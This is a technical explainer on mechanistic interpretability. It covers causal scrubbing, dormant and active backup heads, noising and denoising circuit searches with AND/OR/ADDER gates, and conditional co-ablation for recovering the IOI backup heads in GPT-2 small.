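In the standard account, an induction head's query comes from the current token, its key comes from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, and its value (the information it copies) comes from the attended token. The researchers tested this account for the query, key and value separately and then all together. They then allowed more information through:

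| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add what all first-layer heads contribute through their typical attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
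| 4. As 2, but treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Hypothesis 3 has the highest score partly because it leaves the four heads alone without describing what they do. Hypothesis 4 describes three of them as attending to every copy of the current token, which gives nearly the same output as attending to the current token itself.

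The standard account failed because it left out information that the induction heads were already using. Resampling removed that information, and the loss rose. This is evidence that causal scrubbing can find omitted components that are active in the intact model.

### Active and dormant branches under resampling

A dormant backup gives a different result. The argument here comes from applying the algorithm to an invented model, not from a published experiment.

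Suppose a model classifies sequences as balanced or unbalanced, and half of its inputs are balanced. Branch A outputs +1 if the sequence is balanced and −1 if it isn't. The model outputs "balanced" if A or a second branch, B, outputs +1. An analyst has found only A, so the analyst's hypothesis treats B as irrelevant.

Under active redundancy, B always gives the same output as A. The algorithm gives A an input that agrees with the reference, so A's output is still correct, but B's output comes from a random input and is +1 half the time.

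| Reference sequence | A | B, from a random input | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +1 | +1 or −1 | Always right |
| Unbalanced | −1 | +1 or −1 | Wrong half the time |

Half the references are unbalanced and half of those lead to a wrong answer, so the scrubbed model is wrong in a quarter of cases. The intact model is never wrong, so the test rejects the incomplete hypothesis.

Now suppose B is dormant. It reads A's output and outputs 0 when that output is +1 or −1. If A's output is 0, B does the task itself and outputs +1 or −1. In the intact model, A never outputs 0, so B outputs 0 on every input. Resampling B therefore replaces 0 with 0, and the hypothesis passes with a score of 100%, as it would if B did not exist.

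Running the algorithm for longer or adding more inputs of the same kind would not help. Each irrelevant node receives an activation from a normal run on some other input, in which A is also working. Even if the swaps elsewhere in the graph disrupt A, B doesn't respond, because the tree gives B its own copy of A. The definition of a hypothesis even allows the analyst to leave B out of G, because G only has to match the model on the dataset, where B is always 0.

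Chan and colleagues discuss a related case while arguing for resampling. They imagine a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2, but was trained with dropout and can fall back on M3 if M2 is missing. Zero or mean ablation of M2 triggers the fallback, so M2 looks unimportant. Resampling M2 gives it a normal-looking but wrong value, so M3 stays inactive and performance falls, which correctly shows that M2 matters. However, resampling is unsuitable for finding M3, because an analyst who names M1 and M2 as the circuit and resamples M3 would see no change if M3 is constant while M2 works.

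The eight IOI backup heads are only partly dormant. Resampling them in the intact model could show what they contribute there, but not how much more they contribute once the name movers are removed.

### Scrubbing after ablating the primary set

The remedy is to change the model first and then scrub it. In the invented example, the analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Fix A's output at 0 everywhere, including the copy that B reads. If the analyst ablates A only on its direct path to the output, B still receives +1 or −1 and stays inactive.
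2. Measure this ablated model without scrubbing it. B has taken over, so every answer is right.
3. Scrub the ablated model under the original hypothesis. A is constant and B now receives a random input, so B outputs the wrong sign half the time and the model is wrong in half of cases.
4. Add B to the hypothesis as a branch that computes whether the sequence is balanced, and scrub again. B now receives only inputs that agree with the reference, and the errors disappear.

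The difference between the results of steps 2 and 3 reveals the backup. Step 2 gives F(M∖K) and step 3 gives F(C∖K), so the difference is the incompleteness score for K = {A}, with the complement ablated by resampling. Ordinary scrubbing leaves the circuit intact, so it corresponds to K = ∅. It can impose stricter conditions than a faithfulness test, but neither procedure disables the primary set.

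This version also has the same problems as matched removals. The analyst has to know the primary set, and any backup that activates only after B fails remains hidden. The replacement value also matters, because B would never activate if the analyst resampled A in step 1 instead of setting it to 0. Zero ablation and mean ablation both work in this example because A's average output is 0.

In the comments on Redwood Research's post, a reader suggested adding interventions that should change the model's behaviour, to check that they do. The team replied that this could push the model far outside its normal range of activations, so a hypothesis might fail even though it correctly explained the model's normal behaviour. The same concern applies to ablating the primary set. The hypothesis that A performs the task is true of the intact model, and step 3 refutes only the stronger claim that no other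 component could perform it.

### False hypotheses that pass

Chan and colleagues describe several ways a false or incomplete hypothesis can score well even when no component is dormant. In each, causal scrubbing breaks a link that was hurting the model's performance, and the resulting improvement hides another omission in the hypothesis.

In one example, an induction head adds 10 to the correct logit, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3, for a total of 10. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head also gives 10, because the omitted contributions cancel. Matched removals have the same weakness when the hypothesis omits both a backup and a suppressor. Chan and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be rare, but point out that an analyst could produce it by adding helpful components to the hypothesis until the total matches.

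In another example, a model's prediction includes a random error E. The researcher can rewrite E as ½E + ½E and treat the halves as two irrelevant nodes. If the algorithm draws the halves from different inputs, they partly cancel, and the variance of their sum is half that of E. The scrubbed model then looks more accurate than the real one.

Something similar probably happened in the parenthesis experiments. Hypothesis 3c was more specific than 3a, but it recovered 84% of the loss, compared with 77% for 3a. Drawing the parts of each position's input separately diluted the stray warning signals that caused errors in head 2.1. Chan and colleagues concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

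A hypothesis can even supply information the model lacks. In their third example, a model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash (a scrambled code computed from the number) in either an easy or a hard game, which are equally common.

| Game | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can't compute hashes, so it guesses in easy games and answers "I don't know" in hard ones. Its average score is 0.25. According to a false hypothesis, it outputs its guess in easy games and the correct answer in hard ones. For each hard game, the algorithm looks for inputs with the same output under this hypothesis. About half the time, it finds an easy game in which the model's guess matches the hard game's correct answer. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points on hard games and, if its guesses are evenly split, about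 2.6 overall, because the hypothesis supplies correct answers through the choice of inputs.

Other limits come from the data. The algorithm only swaps activations between inputs with exactly equal values in I, which suits yes/no features better than continuous ones. It can't test a claim about a rare combination of properties if only one input has it, and it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. This is why hypothesis 1a scored 88% even though it omitted the check on the first parenthesis.

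Chan and colleagues propose an adversarial check. A second researcher, the adversary, adds details to the hypothesis that forbid some of the swaps, and looks for additions that change the score. In the induction example, the adversary would add the inhibitory head. The explained total would fall from 10 to 7, revealing that components worth 3 are missing. The proposal is unfinished because the adversary may want to divide the model into nodes in a way that doesn't fit the original graph.

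The adversarial check would also fail to detect a dormant backup. The adversary can forbid the algorithm to swap B's activations, but those swaps only replace 0 with 0, so the score stays the same unless the adversary is also allowed to ablate A.

### Disagreement over what the scores mean

Commenters on the 2022 post disagreed about how strict a test should be. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, welcomed the method but worried that it set the bar too high for calling something a circuit. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, had the opposite concern. A few months after publication, he wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the percentages. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation is mostly right but lacks some minor factors, or that it is basically wrong. He proposed judging explanations by what researchers can do with them, such as whether they help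 construct inputs that make the model fail.

In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He said the main contribution was negative results, including mediocre ones on IOI, and that these had led Redwood Research to give up interpretability work. He thought few others had adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he believed they were. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with some success on very small models, and that published explanations of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up well.

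The dispute concerns low scores, from which an analyst can at least infer that something is missing or wrong. High scores are the problem for detecting backups, because even a perfect score in the intact model does not rule out a complete but dormant second mechanism.

### Interchange interventions in causal abstraction

A related family of tests comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use this theory as a common framework for many interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing. The theory's central operation is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. The researcher intervenes on matching variables in the neural network and the simple model, then compares the two outputs. Interchange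 intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the outputs agree.

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the interpretation's values unchanged. Interchange interventions can also change a value, to check that the network's output changes as predicted. The two methods therefore sometimes disagree. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared them with a third method in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* and found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

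Another derivation shows that backups can cause such a disagreement. The hypothesis is again that only A matters, and A is given its output from a random second input. If the original sequence is balanced and the second is not, A changes from +1 to −1 and the hypothesis predicts the answer "unbalanced". An active B still outputs +1, so the network answers "balanced". This combination of inputs occurs a quarter of the time. A dormant B that activates only when A is 0 does nothing, because −1 is a normal value for A, so the network's answer always matches the prediction.

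Now consider a B that corrects A. It outputs +1 if the sequence is balanced and A has failed to output +1, and 0 otherwise. In the intact model A is always right, so this B is also constantly 0, and causal scrubbing misses it. An interchange intervention puts the wrong value into A while B still reads the original sequence. B then activates and overrides the change. The table gives the share of cases in which each test finds an error or a mismatch:

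| Test of the hypothesis that only A matters | Active B | B that activates when A is 0 | B that corrects A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing, intact model | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Interchange interventions on A | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Causal scrubbing with A fixed at 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An interchange intervention can detect the correcting backup because it changes A and lets everything downstream respond. Causal scrubbing gives each branch its own copy of the input, so B never receives the wrong value from A. Both tests miss the backup that needs A to be 0, because they give A only values that it takes on ordinary inputs.

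## Combining noising and denoising to find redundant paths

Most of the tests so far start from a model that does the task and remove parts of it. If two paths carry the same information, removing one changes little, so a search that works only by removal tends to discard one path or both. Researchers can also start from a run in which the model fails and put parts back. Restoring either path may then recover the answer, so this test can reveal both.

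### Two directions of patching

Heimersheim and Nanda call these two approaches noising and denoising. Both need a clean prompt, on which the model does the task, and a corrupted copy of it. For IOI, the corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with "Alice". The researcher runs one prompt and overwrites part of the run with values saved from the other:

- **Noising** inserts a corrupted value into the clean run. If performance falls, the model needed the component in that run.
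- **Denoising** inserts a clean value into the corrupted run. If performance recovers, the component was enough to restore the behaviour.

Resampling ablation is a form of noising. Noising and denoising can find different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the logit of "Prize". Noising one component at a time finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's saved value already reflects everything computed before it in the clean run.

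### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes circuits as combinations of three logic gates. In each gate, two or more senders feed one receiver. The paper's toy model has two senders, here called X and Y, which output 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. The receiver adds their outputs to get s and then applies a function:

- **AND:** max(0, s − 1)
- **OR:** 1 − max(0, 1 − s)
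- **ADDER:** s, with Y's clean output raised to 1.5

| X | Y | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and denoising in the bottom row, and changing one sender leads to a middle row in either case. Noising one sender of the OR gate leaves the output at 1, so noising misses OR gates, but denoising one raises the output from 0 to 1. Denoising one sender of the AND gate leaves the output at 0, so denoising misses AND gates, but noising one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The ADDER gate's output changes under both noising and denoising.

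The researchers acknowledge that other gates exist, such as XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one sender is clean. Noising one sender when both are clean, or denoising one when both are corrupted, raises the XOR output from 0 to 1, so XOR would look like an ADDER in these two tests.

The gates also determine how few edges a circuit needs. The smallest faithful circuit has every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit has every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. The second result depends on measuring completeness by removing the whole circuit. Removing one input disables an AND gate, so the circuit can omit the other input and still count as complete. Such a circuit can't do the task alone, and it would fail Wang and colleagues' criterion even with K = ∅. The proofs also assume that each receiver connects directly to the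 output.

### What automatic searches do with an OR gate

Most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising. They fall into three families, and each treats an OR gate differently.

ACDC, the edge-removal method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), is a greedy search that works back from the output. It scores each removal by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If removing an edge increases the divergence from the intact model's output by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. In an OR gate, deleting X first changes nothing. Deleting Y would then lower the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps Y. If it had tested Y first, it would have kept X instead.

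Edge attribution patching (EAP), a method related to EAP-IG, scores edges without deleting any. An edge's score is the difference between its corrupted and clean values, multiplied by the gradient of the loss in the clean run. In the toy OR gate, s is 2 in the clean run, where the function is flat, so the gradient is 0. Both edges therefore score 0, and EAP keeps neither.

Edge Pruning learns a mask for each edge, a number that determines whether the edge stays in the circuit. The masks are trained so that the circuit matches the model's output with few edges. One edge of an OR gate is enough to match the output, and a second only makes the circuit larger. Which edge remains depends on the masks' starting values.

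Under denoising, all three methods find both OR edges but miss at least one AND edge. Suppose a greedy search restores X first in the corrupted run. The output doesn't change, so the search marks X as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring Y then changes the output, so the search keeps only Y. Edge Pruning also keeps one AND edge, while EAP keeps none.

### The combined objective and the set rule

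Since each direction finds what the other misses, the researchers use both. Their objective is to choose the circuit C that minimises

E[D(M(x) ‖ C(x; x̃)) + D(M(x̃) ‖ C(x̃; x))]

subject to a limit on the number of edges. Here x is the clean prompt, x̃ is the corrupted prompt and D is KL divergence. M(x) is the model's output on x. C(x; x̃) is the output when the circuit's edges process x and all other edges carry values saved from x̃.

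The first term measures faithfulness. For the second, the circuit processes the corrupted prompt while every other edge carries its saved value from the clean prompt. This term is small if those clean values can't restore the answer. It resembles the whole-circuit removal test, but in that test the rest of the model recomputes its values instead of using saved ones.

Each method needs a small change to combine noising and denoising. ACDC deletes an edge only if the combined change from both is below τ, and EAP adds the two gradient scores. Edge Pruning learns a separate mask for each and averages them, in case the two terms interfered during training. The combined versions need at most twice as much compute.

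Running the two directions separately also lets the researchers label the edges:

- Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
- Edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

*CLUE* (2025), a method for making language models forget selected information, uses the same rule.

The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. Suppose an ADDER edge ranks 80th by noising and 90th by denoising. If the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit has 60, the edge appears only in the noising circuit, and the rule wrongly labels it AND. The researchers compared a 100-edge noising circuit for IOI with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges, and labelling errors were lowest when the sizes were similar. Across methods and tasks, the best ratio of noising to denoising edges was between 1.03:1 and 1.12:1, which they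 rounded to 1:1.

If the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. The rule then labels equal numbers of edges AND and OR, whatever the model contains, so we can't use these counts to measure how common redundancy is.

### Results in GPT-2 small

The researchers tested GPT-2 small on IOI, the greater-than task and syntactic agreement, where the model must continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They built circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges and measured the model's performance after removing each circuit. The table gives accuracy on IOI, where lower accuracy means that removing the circuit did more damage.

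| Method | Edges removed | Found by noising | Found by denoising | Found by both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| EAP | 100 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| EAP | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EAP | 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Edge Pruning | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
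| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Removing a combined circuit does more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference is largest for EAP, as expected, because EAP finds no OR edges by noising. In eight of the nine rows, denoising alone provides most of the improvement, which is unsurprising because the denoising objective closely resembles the test.

Denoising circuits alone were less faithful than noising circuits, while combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits, or more faithful in the case of EAP. The preprint of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* acknowledges that this similarity makes it hard to show directly that its circuits are superior.

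A smaller experiment used matched removals, with random sets K of two to five components. With 30 sets, the average gap between circuit and model was 0.3 for the combined method and 1.2 to 1.6 for the three original methods. This is better evidence of completeness than the removal results, because the combined objective does not directly optimise for this gap. With only five sets, the scores varied so much that the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The researchers therefore prefer whole-circuit removal. But if the score depends heavily on the choice of K, some sets must produce much larger gaps than others, and an average can hide them.

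They also checked the gates by ablating pairs of edges that enter the same receiver and measuring how much the receiver still affected the output:

| Edges left intact | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The pattern fits the definitions, but partly because the set rule had already sorted the edges by how the output responds when a single edge changes.

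In the IOI circuits found with ACDC, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate token and previous token heads that an induction head needs. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate. The examples include several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover through an OR gate, but no OR gate between a name mover and its backup.

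### Why repeated searches return different circuits

If a search keeps an arbitrary edge of each OR gate, running it again may return a different circuit. To measure this, the researchers extracted circuits with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed, known as the Hamming distance. They report how much lower the average distance was for combined circuits than for noising circuits:

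| Edges in circuit (IOI) | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The combined circuits were more consistent in every case, and EAP, which has no arbitrary OR edges to choose between, improved least. The figures are reductions, so they don't show how much variation remained. Two circuits of 5,000 edges can differ by up to 10,000 edges, and a reduction of 509.5 is about 5% of that maximum.

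Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar dependence on arbitrary choices. They ran ACDC on IOI several times, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. Edge Pruning's circuits also varied with the random seed. They had 35 of 644 edges in common when the method optimised for the task alone, and 226 of 787 when it had to match the model's whole output distribution.

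However, OR gates can't explain all the variation. EAP has no search order and no random starting point, yet Chen and colleagues got different circuits from it by changing only the names in the IOI prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces such instability to the importance scores, which differ from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure each effect exactly. An average over a limited set of prompts is therefore uncertain, and a small difference in score can decide whether an edge passes the cutoff. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that a modified version of EAP-IG gives more stable circuits across samples of 1,000 prompts, with similar faithfulness. It also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits. Disagreement between runs is therefore a reason to look for redundant paths, but it doesn't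 prove that they exist.

Chen and colleagues also searched for redundancy by penalising each new circuit for reusing an earlier one's edges. They found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model scored about 46%, close to guessing between the two names.

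Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model fails. The second circuit may need the 96 edges it shares with the first, or other surviving edges may interfere with it. Like the copying circuits, both would pass the removal test, even though each omits most of another circuit that can do the task.

Chen and colleagues argue that such alternatives are active in normal operation and so differ from backup heads. Their main experiment doesn't establish this, because it tests each circuit with the rest of the model disabled, and a dormant backup could also do the task then.

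### Whether denoising finds a dormant backup

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, since either the original head or its backup is enough. This picture fits active redundancy but not a dormant backup, whose output depends on whether the original head is working.

In the earlier example, head A contributes 3, and its backup B contributes 0 while A works and 2.5 when A outputs 0. If A outputs 0 on the corrupted prompt, B would take over, but the prompt contains no answer for it to copy, so B also outputs 0.

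| Run | A | B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Clean, with B noised | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with B's output denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with B's view of the prompt denoised | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ordinary denoising misses B because it inserts B's output from the clean run. In that run A was working and B was idle, so the patch replaces 0 with 0. With a fixed OR gate, B's saved output would have contained the answer.

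The last row shows how to avoid this. The researcher restores only the information that B reads from the prompt and lets B compute a new output. A is still at 0, so B takes over. This works only if the corrupted prompt puts A into a state that activates B. The researcher must also restore the information only on B's incoming edges, because if A and B read from the same earlier head, restoring that head everywhere would reactivate A and keep B inactive.

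The combined method would not reach this result with ACDC. ACDC works back from the output and first tests the edge leaving B. Both noising and denoising replace 0 with 0 on that edge, so ACDC deletes it, and nothing entering B can then affect the output. EAP's denoising score would be high for the edge carrying the prompt information into B, but still 0 for the edge leaving B.

The circuit {A} even gets a perfect score on the combined objective. In the first term, A supplies 3 and B's saved corrupted output is 0, which matches the clean model. In the second, A supplies 0 and B's saved clean output is 0, which matches the corrupted model. The whole-circuit removal test would show that B is missing from the circuit, because B is recomputed in that test and supplies 2.5.

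The IOI backups are only partly dormant, so denoising their saved outputs would restore what they contribute in the intact model, but not what they add once the name movers are removed. To test how well intact-model measurements identify these backups, Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by single ablation and by two gradient estimates. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

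## Searching for backups after the known circuit is removed

A dormant backup does little in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues search for backups after removing the primary set. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), ablates each remaining component once with the primary set in place and once without it. It then ranks the components by how much more effect their ablation has without the primary set. High-ranking components are candidates to add to an incomplete circuit.

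### The conditional co-ablation score

The analyst supplies the primary set S, such as the three name movers. Every other head is a candidate, u. Let z(M) be the model's logits at the answer position after the set M is ablated. The procedure is:

1. Run the intact model, which gives z(∅).
2. Ablate u alone and record the change in the logits, z(∅) − z({u}).
3. Ablate S alone, which gives z(S).
4. Ablate S and u together and record the further change, z(S) − z(S ∪ {u}).
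5. Measure the size of both changes and take the difference.

If E is the measure of size, the score is

comp_u(S) = E(z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})) − E(z(∅) − z({u}))

A dormant backup gets a high score because its effect is small before the removal and large afterwards. An irrelevant head scores about 0, and so does an important head whose effect stays the same.

Steps 1 and 3 each take one run, and every candidate head takes two more. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so the method needs 284 runs in total. On one GPU with 48 prompts, scoring took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

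Gong and colleagues measure size by the effect on the whole output distribution:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. E is therefore a weighted variance. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift common to all logits, which would not affect the probabilities. The weights make changes to likely tokens count more. In matrix form the sum is vᵀFv, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a distribution is to small changes in its logits.

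With only two possible tokens, the sum reduces to p(1 − p)d², where d is the change in the logit difference. In the earlier model, head A contributes 3, and its backup, B, contributes 0 while A works and 2.5 once A is gone. A logit difference of 3 gives the right token a probability of 0.953, so p(1 − p) is 0.045. Ablating B has no effect in the intact model, but after A is ablated, ablating B changes the logit difference by 2.5, so B's score is 0.045 × 2.5², or 0.28.

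The measure doesn't use the correct answer, so the analyst needs no labelled data. It also ignores the direction of an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. The head switches from hurting the task to helping it, but its effect gets smaller. If E measured only the logit difference, 11.2 would get a negative score.

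### Two components that look the same in the intact model

Gong and colleagues support the method with two propositions. The first is that, in the intact model, a dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component on three measurements: the component's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the component alone.

The proof is an example with a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with an activation of 1. The primary set supplies a signal q, which is 1 while the set is present and 0 once it is removed. The model's output is

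q + (1 − q)b

and n does not appear in it at all.

| Primary set | Output | Output without b | Output without n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, and ablating either one leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also 0 for both, because the factor (1 − q) is 0. Any score computed only from activation, ablation effect and gradient therefore ranks b and n equally. After the primary set is removed, ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

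This proves that such a failure is possible, but not that every real backup looks like an irrelevant head. It also doesn't address other evidence from the intact model, such as a head's weights, the tokens it attends to, and how its activity relates to that of other heads.

### The change in effect as a sum of interactions

The other proposition is that removing S changes a candidate's effect by the sum of the candidate's interactions with each member of S and each combination of members.

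Suppose S contains two heads, A₁ and A₂, which each contribute 2. The candidate B contributes 0 when both heads are intact, 0.5 when one is removed, and 2 when both are removed.

| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| A₁ (or A₂) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| A₁ (or A₂) and B | 2 | 2 |
| A₁ and A₂ | 2 | 2 |
| A₁, A₂ and B | 0 | 4 |

The interaction of a pair is the loss from ablating both heads minus the losses from ablating each alone. For A₁ and B it is 2 − 1.5 − 0 = 0.5, and it is the same for A₂ and B. For A₁ and A₂ it is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. The three-way interaction is whatever remains of the joint loss after subtracting the three single losses and the three pair interactions:

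4 − (1.5 + 1.5 + 0) − (0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 1

After A₁ and A₂ are ablated, ablating B causes a further loss of 4 − 2 = 2. This is the sum of B's effect in the intact model (0), its pairwise interactions with A₁ and A₂ (0.5 each), and the three-way interaction (1). An analyst who measured only pairs would miss the three-way interaction and predict a loss of 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the same kind of sum for activation patching. Separating its terms takes many runs because it requires testing every combination of heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 1,024 combinations of just ten IOI heads. Conditional co-ablation gives the total without separating the terms. For the IOI name movers, Gong and colleagues also added up only the pair interactions. This took 567 runs instead of 283 and recovered the known backups slightly less well.

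The terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Suppose B compensates for the loss of A₁ or A₂ only if the other is still working, so it contributes 0.5 when exactly one is missing and nothing otherwise. The pair interactions are still 0.5 each, but the three-way interaction is −1, so the sum is 0. B would get a score of 0 if S contained both heads and a positive score if S contained only one.

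The sum also omits interactions among the candidates, so backups can mask each other. Suppose A has two backups, B₁ and B₂, and each can supply the full 2.5 alone.

| Heads ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A | 2.5 |
| A and B₁ | 2.5 |
| A and B₂ | 2.5 |
| A, B₁ and B₂ | 0 |

Both backups score 0, although the model depends on them entirely once A is gone. Matched removals avoid this because they ablate the whole complement at once. To find the pair by co-ablation, an analyst would have to test candidates two at a time, or 9,870 pairs for 141 heads.

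The eight IOI backups seem to mask each other's effects only slightly. With the name movers removed, ablating a single backup lowers the logit difference by 0.10 on average, so the eight separate losses add up to about 0.8. Ablating all eight together lowers it by about 1.0.

If a backup activates only after another backup fails, the analyst can add the backups already found to S and search again. The measurements from the intact model remain valid, so each further search takes about one run per candidate.

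### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on IOI because Wang and colleagues had documented eight backups there. They used 96 prompts and zero ablation, and repeated the experiment with four samples of prompts.

Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, although they had directly contributed 2.52. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, and that of the remaining 133 heads by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the heads' compensation therefore came from outside the documented backups.

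Some of that half comes from the negative name movers, which suppress the answer less once the name movers are gone. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) compared three interactions between groups of IOI heads and found that the one between the name movers and the negative name movers helped most in predicting the results of new ablations. Ranking heads by how much their effects grow is not designed to find the negative name movers, because their effects usually shrink when they suppress the answer less.

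The backups and the name movers also interact strongly. Ablating the 11 heads one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.67, but ablating them together lowered it by 1.30. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes this kind of non-additivity as the signature of redundancy.

The researchers scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

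| Ranking by | States measured | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP* GradDrop, a gradient method designed to reduce distortion from self-repair | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after S is removed | S removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP* GradDrop | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect (CoAx) | Both | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effects | Both | 0.984 |

The improvement comes mainly from comparing the model with and without S. Measuring only the model without S mixes backups with heads that were important all along, and subtracting each head's earlier effect removes those heads. The choice of measure matters less, since replacing E with the plain squared size of the logit change still gives 0.905.

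The best intact-model estimate of a head's importance gives 0.665, but other measurements of the intact model score higher. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers across prompts gives 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the correct name gives 0.96, but only an analyst who already knows how name movers work could choose that measure.

An ROC-AUC of 0.941 also makes the ranking look more precise than it is. On average, about eight of the 133 non-backup heads rank above a given backup. The top eight heads contained only four of the eight backups, and the top 20 contained six.

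One reason is that E squares the effects. A head whose effect grows from 1 to 1.1 gains 1.21 − 1 = 0.21, while a dormant head that goes from 0 to 0.4 gains only 0.16. The top eight heads appear to include some that were already important. Ablating one of them lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.11 in the intact model and 0.14 without the name movers, compared with 0.05 and 0.10 for the documented backups. Ranking by the ratio of the two effects favours dormant heads and placed between five and six of the backups in the top eight. Gong and colleagues still prefer the difference, because the proposition about interactions applies to it directly and the ratio is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

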